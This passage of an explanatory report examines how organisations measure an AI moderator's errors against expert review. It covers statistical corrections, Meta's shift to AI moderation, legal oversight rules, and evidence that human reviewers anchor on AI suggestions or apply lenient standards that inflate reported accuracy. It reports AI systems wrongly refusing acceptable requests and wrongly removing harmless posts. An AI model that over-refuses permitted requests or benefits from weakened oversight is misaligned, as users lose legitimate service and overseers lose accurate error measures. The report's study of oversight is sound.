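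Their interval combines the uncertainty in the AI's rate with the uncertainty in its sensitivity and specificity. For the month with 18% refusals, it runs from about 8.5% to 21%. The AI ruled on 10,000 requests, but about 97% of the variance comes from the expert's 200 cases (20 violations and 180 acceptable requests). Having the AI rule on more requests would therefore hardly narrow the interval.

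Sometimes the expert's own count gives a more precise estimate than correcting the AI's count. In the month of the review, the expert found violations in 10% of a random sample, with a margin of about four percentage points. Correcting the AI's 15% with the formula also gives 10%, but with a margin of over five points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. For all seven AI judges they examined, spending the labelling budget on human evaluation would have given a less variable estimate. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected AI judge did better. The formula is most useful for cases that no expert has sampled.

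The correction can also fail. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses, and dividing by a number near 0 magnifies small mistakes in the other figures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions produced a confident but false result that the better model was worse. The same could happen to a company that measured its AI's error rates on requests in English and applied them to requests in Croatian.

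A smaller difficulty is that the correction can give a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The AI judge had a specificity of 91 in 94, so it would call about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. If it calls a smaller share similar, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. In the worked example, the estimate would be negative whenever the AI refused fewer than 7.8% of requests.

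### Adding the AI's decisions to an expert sample

If experts review a random sample of the current month's cases, the team can combine their rulings with the AI's decisions on the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this that needs no assumptions about how the AI works. The estimate is the AI's average over all cases plus the experts' average correction in the sample.

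Suppose the expert's 200 requests came from the month in which the AI refused 18%. The AI refused 30 of those 200 and the expert refused 20, so the average correction is −10/200, or −5 percentage points. The estimate for the whole month is 18% − 5%, or 13%. The expert refused only 10% of the sample, but the AI also refused less of the sample (15%) than of the whole month (18%). The sample probably contained too few violations by chance, and the method adjusts for that.

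With an AI as inaccurate as this one, the adjustment adds about as much noise as it removes, and the margin remains about four points either way. A later refinement gives the AI's decisions a weight between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the experts' sample alone. In the worked example the best weight is about 0.5, so the estimate is the expert's 10% plus half of the three-point difference between the month and the sample, or 11.5%. The margin shrinks to about 3.3 points, the same as if the expert had reviewed about 310 requests instead of 200.

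*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because the reviewed cases and the remaining cases often come from different sources. If the expert's sample came from the earlier month, when 10% of requests were violations, subtracting five points from 18% would be a mistake. The AI would now have more violations to miss and fewer acceptable requests to refuse, so its refusal rate would exceed the true violation rate by only about 3.8 points, and the right answer would be the 14% that Rogan-Gladen gives.

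The choice therefore depends on what the team thinks has stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference is the better method if the team has a fresh random sample, and it remains valid even if the AI has changed since the last review. If the sample is old and the mix of cases has changed, only Rogan-Gladen is suitable, provided the AI still makes each kind of error at the same rate.

### Meta's figures for wrongful removals

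In one quarter in late 2024, Meta took action against 66.6 million pieces of adult content, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Davy tried to find out whether Meta had begun to remove more acceptable posts. Appeals had stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggested that it had. But nobody outside the company could say how many removals were wrong. A group of independent experts that the company had commissioned asked it as early as 2019 to publish precision and recall.

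Meta published its precision for the first time in December 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta also reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all content people produced. It described its fourth-quarter mistake rate as consistent with this, apart from the brief bug. By mid-2026 precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

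The same wrong removals can be counted as a share of all removals or as a share of all posts, and the first figure may sound much worse. If people publish 100,000 posts and a platform removes 900 of them, 90 wrongly, then 10% of its removals are wrong and it has wrongly removed 0.09% of all posts.

The smaller figure is a weak test of how accurate the removals are. A platform that removed one post in 2,000 at random would get nearly all of its removals wrong, but it could still report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. The figure is low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. The chance that a given removal was a mistake is closer to one in ten.

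Neither percentage shows how many people are affected. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, a total of over 52 million.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the company calculates such counts separately for each policy area. Each quarter, Meta acts against hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so overall precision mostly reflects how well it recognises spam. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with a precision of 92% and 8 million posts for incitement with a precision of 50%. Overall precision would be 91%, although 4 million posts, half of those removed for incitement, would have been removed wrongly. People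 who post about wars or protests would need the separate figure for incitement.

These figures cover Meta's enforcement by both people and machines, so they are not error rates for its AI. Precision also leaves out every violation that Meta failed to remove, so a platform could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

### When the expert is wrong

The most serious objection to this view is that all these methods treat the expert's ruling as the truth. An expert who makes mistakes will report errors the AI didn't make and miss some that it did.

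An AI that never made a mistake would still appear to miss many violations if it were judged against a fairly good expert. Suppose that 20 of 200 requests are true violations and the AI refuses exactly those 20. The expert recognises 90% of violations and wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable requests, and so refuses 18 of the 20 violations and 9 of the 180 acceptable requests. The AI's measured precision is 18 of 20, or 90%. Its measured sensitivity is 18 of 27, or 67%, so the team would conclude that it misses a third of all violations.

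The expert's own mistakes distort estimates of rare errors most. In the worked example, the expert found four missed violations among the 170 requests that the AI permitted. An expert who wrongly refused 2% of acceptable requests would, on average, report about three such violations by mistake. A confidence interval doesn't account for these mistakes, because it measures only sampling variation. A larger sample doesn't remove them either, because their number grows in proportion to the number of requests reviewed.

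Mistakes that the expert and the AI share, by contrast, make the AI's measured error rate too low. Such mistakes are likely if the AI learned from rulings by people with the same training as the expert.

#### What a second opinion repairs

Repeated review works well against slips. If three experts like the one above ruled on each request separately and the majority decided, they would recognise 97% of violations and wrongly refuse 0.7% of acceptable requests. The perfect AI's measured sensitivity would rise from 67% to 94%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a version that needs fewer reviews, used for samples of removed content. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people check an item and a third break the tie if they disagree.

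Giving a second expert only the cases on which the AI and the first expert disagreed would save more effort, but it can only improve the AI's results. In the worked example, the second expert would review 18 requests instead of 200. If the expert upholds 5 of the 14 disputed refusals, precision rises from 53% to 70%, while any mistakes among the 182 matching decisions stay hidden. If three of the 166 requests that both permitted were really violations, the AI missed seven violations rather than four, and its sensitivity was 16 of 23, or 70%. A team that re-examines the disagreements should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the matches.

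The calculation for three experts assumes that their mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply when they share a misreading, as in the Pied Piper case. Only someone with the authority to interpret the rule can correct a shared misreading, by ruling on some of the same cases.

Some requests may have no single right answer. When the independent experts asked Facebook for precision and recall in 2019, the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although Davy points out that it already used them internally. Lee and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling their differences. A majority vote is such a procedure, but on an ambiguous request the result may depend only on which reviewers were on duty. A team can at least count how many of the AI's supposed errors involve ambiguous requests. If the experts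 split on 6 of the 14 wrong refusals, the other 8 are a safer minimum for the number of errors, and the rule may need rewriting to settle the 6.

Measured rates can also move when only the reviewers have changed. Meta measured a rise in nudity and violence in the third quarter of 2025 and attributed much of it to changes in reviewer training and workflow. A company that wants to compare its AI's error rates over time can guard against this by having its current reviewers do a blind review of some cases from the earlier sample.

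## The view that human review often fails as a check

Agreement statistics and error rates are only as reliable as the reviews they are based on. Sceptics argue that people often check a computer's decisions badly, and that organisations can benefit from having the check whether or not it works.

Green (2021) makes the fullest case for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a study of 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that most research contradicts this.

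### How overseers go wrong

Human overseers sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

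Explanations and training, the usual remedies, have had disappointing results. Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and others in which training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. Part of the problem is that organisations tend to adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

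That last argument applies better to predictions than to policy decisions. Nobody in court can know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but an expert who knows a use policy can read a request and rule on it. Green also mentions that human review succeeded in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk.

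Even so, an organisation can't assume overrides are improvements. Suppose a member of staff in the worked example checks each of the AI's 30 refusals before it takes effect, and reverses 7 of the 14 wrong refusals but also 4 of the 16 right ones.

| | AI alone | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 14 | 7 |
| Missed violations | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 53% | 63% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

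The review made things worse if a missed violation is more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A log of overrides wouldn't show this, because it would record that the reviewer reversed 11 of 30 refusals but not which reversals were right. That many reversals would look like vigorous oversight. The reviewer also had no chance to catch the four violations the AI originally missed, because nobody sent the reviewer the cases the AI had allowed.

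### False security and misplaced blame

Green's second objection is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a faulty system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate enough.

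The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

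Better reviewers would only partly answer this objection. If a system is unjust no matter how accurate it is, as critics say of police facial recognition, effective oversight makes it harder to argue that the system should not be used at all.

### What the law requires

Legislators have kept adding such rules. In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

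None of this applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, the National Law Review reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects other causes of over-reliance, such as the context in which people use the system.

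Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Green objects that this wording lets an employer or agency escape the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. European and British regulators have tried to prevent this by saying that token human review does not count.

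Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints about moderation under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a complaint.

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the result as more permissive and built around safeguards. Meaningful human involvement still matters because it determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. The legal publisher Chambers explains that this involvement must be active and genuine, so a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO put its updated guidance out for consultation in March 2026 (ICO, *Automated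 decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

Human review seems to fall well short in practice. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

These laws cover the reviewer's powers and awareness in detail, but none sets a minimum share of wrong decisions the reviewer must catch. An organisation could therefore comply with the wording and still not know whether its reviewers catch any.

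### An experiment with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct discriminatory AI advice. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants.

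The applicants were real people from a group of 528 members of the public. Earlier, the group had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game with real money. The professionals had a reason to choose well, because they earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

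People followed the generic AI just as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although they would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the automation bias that the AI Act warns about.

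Even weak influence changed the results. People who decided without AI favoured women over men. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one.

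This is good evidence that putting a person between a biased system and its decisions doesn't remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about people whose task is to find bias. The researchers asked participants to choose profitable applicants, not to look for discrimination, and both AIs gave advice that would have made most participants more money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

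### Fifteen years of quality review for veterans

The evidence that most challenges expert review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and involves no AI. The Board hears appeals from Americans who dispute a ruling on their veterans' benefits. About 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, or more than two per judge every working day. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme, in which full-time staff attorneys read a random sample of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

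Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The attorneys had reviewed between 5% and 10% of them. If the attorneys had removed errors, veterans should have appealed less often against the reviewed decisions, and the courts should have overturned fewer of them. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or on the courts' rulings. Their estimates were precise, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

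The Board nevertheless used the programme to tell Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed against decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the study from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

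These two figures may be compatible, because veterans, like the users of online platforms, don't appeal at random. If they appealed against 5% of the decisions that the attorneys passed as correct and won three-quarters of those appeals, the courts would have sent back fewer than 4% of all the decisions passed.

Ho and colleagues concluded from the internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because the Board wanted a high accuracy figure and every error the attorneys recorded lowered it. SIEPR describes the method of counting errors as extremely deferential to the judges. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the office that did the reviews, said it wasted talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

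A lenient standard can raise an AI's reported accuracy without any change in its decisions. In the worked example, the expert disagreed with the AI on 18 of 200 requests, so the reported accuracy was 91%. If the expert had been told to object only to decisions that no reasonable person could defend, and had found 5 of those, the reported accuracy would have been 97.5%.

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used its programme to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. Green says something very similar about human oversight of algorithms, though the Board's overseers were skilled lawyers reviewing judges' decisions. In a later audit, the congressional watchdog GAO found that the Board also tracked how its decisions fared in court, which gives it an outside standard. But the Board had not fully assessed why its common errors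 occurred.

### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

Meta is now making the largest public commitment to AI moderation, and justifies it by comparing the AI with people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) set out the plan in March. The company compares an AI system's rulings with those of its most experienced reviewers, and lets the system make real decisions only once it has consistently done better than the existing methods. People still write the policies, measure performance and make the most serious decisions, including final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account.

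Meta also reported early results from two AI systems. One found more than twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and its error rate was over 60% lower. The other stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had caught before.

#### From half of reviews to 90%

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The company aimed to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). Both figures cover only the work that people would otherwise have done. Older automated systems already handled much of the rest of Meta's moderation.

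The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that, in tests since March, its language models had made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. An insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast change. Observers expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, although Meta said its reason was quality.

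The complaints had grown by November. Harrison Dupré reports that employees told *The Guardian* the change had been "a mess". They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes reversed. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found they no longer existed. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated the 13% and 10% figures, which it said came from its latest tests.

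#### Why both accounts could be true

Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while some users are worse off. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 80% of the test cases are in widely used languages, where the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than people. In the other 20% of cases, it makes 35% more mistakes than people. Overall, the AI makes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.87 times as many mistakes, which is 13% fewer. An employee who handles complaints in one of the less widely used languages would be right to conclude that moderation had become much worse there.

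The figures are also relative, so readers can learn little from them about how often the AI is wrong. A 13% reduction brings the share of mistaken removals to 8.7% if 10% of human removals are mistaken, and to about 35% if 40% are. Meta publishes its overall precision, but that figure covers decisions by people and machines together.

The employees' accounts may also be skewed, because staff who have lost colleagues have reason to be critical and are more likely to hear about the AI's failures than about posts it handled well. A few anonymous interviews can show that a kind of mistake happens, but not how often.

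To check Meta's claim, an outsider would need to know several things about the tests that the company has not explained:

- How Meta chose the test cases, how many there were, and whether they came at random from its real workload.
- Who the people in the comparison were. Beating a contractor who has seconds to decide is easier than beating a specialist with time to think.
- Who decided which rulings were mistakes, and whether they could see which came from the AI.
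- How many wrong removals and missed violations each side made, for each policy and language.
- Which model Meta tested. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, The Decoder reports, but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark.

The choice of judge matters especially because Meta's models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. A judge with the same training as those reviewers could make the same mistakes as the AI and so not count them as errors.

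Checking the employees' claims would require independent speakers of the languages they mention to judge a random sample of removals in those languages against the policy. Knowing how many people are left to hear appeals, and how often they reverse decisions, would help test the complaint that mistakes have become harder to fix.

#### The Oversight Board's position

Days after Meta's March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also argued that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or AI do the work. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so that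 the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones.

In October the Oversight Board announced research on how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that the research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board also asked the public how to test and audit such systems and when they should pass a case to a person. Confidential access is better than a press statement, but unless the Board can publish error counts, everyone else will have to rely on the Board's account of the system instead of Meta's.

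### Whether a validation study escapes the criticism

Defenders of expert review reply that most of these failures happen when people approve individual decisions in a hurry, with the AI's answer in front of them. In a validation study, experts can judge a modest number of cases, take their time and never see the AI's answer.

Approving all 10,000 requests in the worked example at three minutes each would take 500 hours, and the organisation would be tempted to cut the three minutes to one. An expert who spends 15 minutes on each of 200 sampled requests needs only 50 hours.

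Green's argument is compatible with this reply. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, not every way people can govern an algorithm. Green's proposal depends on testing. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that people can oversee it in practice. Developers would run experiments first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

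The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the reply only in part. The AI's advice changed the choices of participants who saw it, which blind review would have prevented. But the 460 people who decided without the AI's advice also discriminated. Blind review therefore keeps the AI's bias out of the reference decisions but doesn't remove the reviewers' own bias.

The veterans' programme is the hardest case for the defenders because it had much of what they recommend: random selection, expert reviewers and a separate team with time to do the work. Yet it failed both to correct decisions and to measure their accuracy credibly. It differed from a good validation study in two ways. The attorneys read the judge's draft instead of ruling on the case themselves, and the Board they worked for defined what counted as an error and benefited when they found few. The study can't show how much each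 difference contributed to the failure, though the researchers mainly blame the Board's conflicting aims.

The evidence supports a narrower distinction than the one the defenders draw. It gives good reason to distrust a reviewer's approval of single decisions, but it doesn't show that a validation study can be trusted merely because it uses a random sample. None of this research tested a blind study with a strict standard, so it doesn't show whether such a study would succeed.

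An organisation can test its reviewers directly by mixing in cases that the rule's final interpreter has already settled, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many they get right. If the AI had wrongly permitted 20 of these requests and the reviewers approved 15 of them, their approval of the AI's other decisions would be weak evidence that those decisions were correct. But an outside body would have to choose the cases and publish the count, because a company that did both itself would have the same temptation as the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

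## Whether reviewers should see the AI's decision

The attorneys who checked veterans' appeals read each judge's draft before they formed a view of the case. Many reviews of AI systems work similarly. The reviewer opens a request, sees that the AI has refused it, and confirms or changes the decision. This is called assisted review, the alternative to blind review.

People who favour blind review want the reference decision to be independent of the system it tests. If the AI's ruling has influenced the expert's, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the AI is right. People who favour assisted review argue that it may be quicker and that the AI may notice something a reviewer would miss, such as a sentence deep in a product's documentation that shows a breach. An expert reviewing blind who misses that sentence will record the AI's correct decision as an error.

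Some of this disagreement comes from confusing approval with validation. Advice from an accurate system may help a person who approves individual decisions, but in validation it does the most harm in cases where the system is wrong, which are the ones the team most needs to find.

### What a blind study has to hide

Reviewers can often work out the AI's decision from other information, so a blind study may need to hide all of these:

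- The decision, including any answer that the software has already highlighted.
- The AI's reasons, which usually give the decision away and may persuade a reviewer even when they are wrong.
- The AI's confidence.
- Why the team selected the case. A reviewer who knows that a request came from a pile of refusals knows how the AI ruled.
- Other reviewers' rulings.

In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two people checked an AI judge's verdicts on 100 machine-written workflows. They could not see the judge's verdict or reasons, a separate automatic score, or which model and method had produced each workflow.

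Leaving the AI's decision out of the reviewer's file is safer than asking the reviewer to ignore it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of errors in a language model's answers, blinded an outside annotator in this way, using a form that didn't contain the hidden information.

### Four designs

| Design | What the reviewer does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
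| Fully blind | Rules on the case alone | How often the AI matches an independent ruling | The reviewer's own slips look like AI errors |
| Rule first, then see | Makes a ruling that the software locks, then sees the AI's answer and may revise | The same, and how often the AI's answer changes the reviewer's mind | A change of mind may be a correction or a mistake |
| Assisted | Sees the AI's answer, then confirms or changes it | How often a reviewer objects to the AI's decision | Nobody knows how the reviewer would have ruled alone |
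| Blind choice | Picks the better of two rulings without knowing who made them | Whose rulings an expert prefers when they differ | Errors that both rulings share stay hidden |

The rule-first design, also called sequential review, produces two sets of rulings, so a team has to decide in advance which one counts. For *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, three people labelled 100 runs before seeing the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The researchers treated the blind labels as the main result because the reasons might have influenced the labellers' later answers.

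*Tampered ML* (2026), by contrast, relied on the judgement validators made after seeing the answer, since the purpose was to check the answer key. Validators first chose the better of two designs for an experiment, without knowing which one the researchers had tampered with. They were then told, and judged whether the pair was a valid test question. When validators had preferred the original design in the blind step, they went on to call the question valid 93% of the time and never called it invalid, so their approval was probably more than deference to the key.

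In the blind choice, the reviewer judges people's decisions and the AI's in the same way. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three people and five language models label 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI tool, using a list of 72 labels. An education researcher who had done none of the labelling then compared 855 pairs of label sets in random order, and could prefer one set or answer that both or neither were adequate. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

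A study that measured only agreement would have rated the models well below the human coders. Of all the labels that either a person or a model gave a message, both gave 30% on average, compared with 52% for two people. For several labels, the expert also rejected the human coders' shared reading and preferred the models' reading. But all of this depends on one expert's judgement.

A blind choice adds less when the only possible rulings are "permit" and "refuse", because an expert choosing between them is just ruling on the case, knowing that somebody disagreed about it. It is more useful when rulings are on a longer scale or come with written reasons.

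A team should state its review design beside the result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, distinguishes a doctor's "endorsements" from "measurements" and reports the blinding with every rate. In those terms, if experts in an assisted review accept 95% of an AI's decisions, that figure is an endorsement rate, and readers should not compare it with 91% agreement from a blind review.

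### What suggestions did to 410 annotators

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides the clearest evidence that assisted review can inflate an AI's results. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

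Some workers had no help. The rest saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or labels already highlighted on the screen.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's labels, at least three of five people | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4's labels, all five people | 8% | 28% to 38% |
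| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

In the worked example with 200 requests, precision was 16/30 and sensitivity 16/20, so F1 is 0.64. F1 is lower than the raw agreement of 91% because it doesn't count the 166 requests that both the AI and the expert permitted.

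GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns of the table, and only the people's labels changed. A company testing GPT-4 would therefore have reported a score of 0.79 with assisted reviewers and 0.47 with unaided ones, for the same output. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the suggestions from influencing them, since the overlap was above 80% in all three formats.

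The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions in one format found 19.

Assisted workers felt more confident but didn't work faster. Their longer times don't prove that the suggestions slowed them down, because they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

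The participants were online workers, and the labels were subjective enough that people often disagreed even without AI involved. There was also no answer key. With 20 labels to remember, some workers may have missed labels that GPT-4 correctly suggested, so part of the rise may have been a real improvement in the reference. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be harder to influence.

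A much weaker effect would still matter. Suppose the expert in the worked example sees the AI's rulings and defers to the AI on half of the 18 disagreements, accepting 7 of the 14 disputed refusals and 2 of the 4 disputed permissions. Without any change in the AI's decisions, raw agreement rises from 91% to 95.5%, precision from 53% to 77%, sensitivity from 80% to 92%, and Cohen's kappa from 0.59 to 0.81.

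### Whether experts resist

Experiments in medicine can separate helpful advice from anchoring because they compare doctors' answers with a reference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the most alarming result, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience clearly didn't make the doctors immune to wrong suggestions, though few real products would be wrong on 30% of cases.

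Explaining the AI's decision to reviewers may not protect them from its errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

#### Advice at the start or after a provisional ruling

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared assisted review with the rule-first design. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers at the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

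Seeing the AI's answers at the start had a small effect. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its answers at the start, and on 89% when they gave their own answers first. Most findings were absent from most dogs, so both groups would have matched the AI often anyway. When the AI reported that a finding was present, the radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they had seen its answers at the start and 65% if they had answered first. This gap came mainly from findings that were not critical to the dog's health. On critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists took more care.

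Seeing the AI's answer early helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues were most confident in the reference answer, early advice raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was correct and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong.

Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions at the start also agreed more with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 against 0.49. Part of this agreement came from everyone having seen the same suggestions, but a team could easily mistake it for a sign of a better panel.

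The radiologists who ruled first revised only 70 of 10,560 rulings, which was about 5% of the rulings where they had disagreed with the AI. Of the 70 revisions, 65 moved towards the AI's answer. So the design protected the radiologists' independence but gave the AI little chance to correct them.

#### When the AI shows its sources

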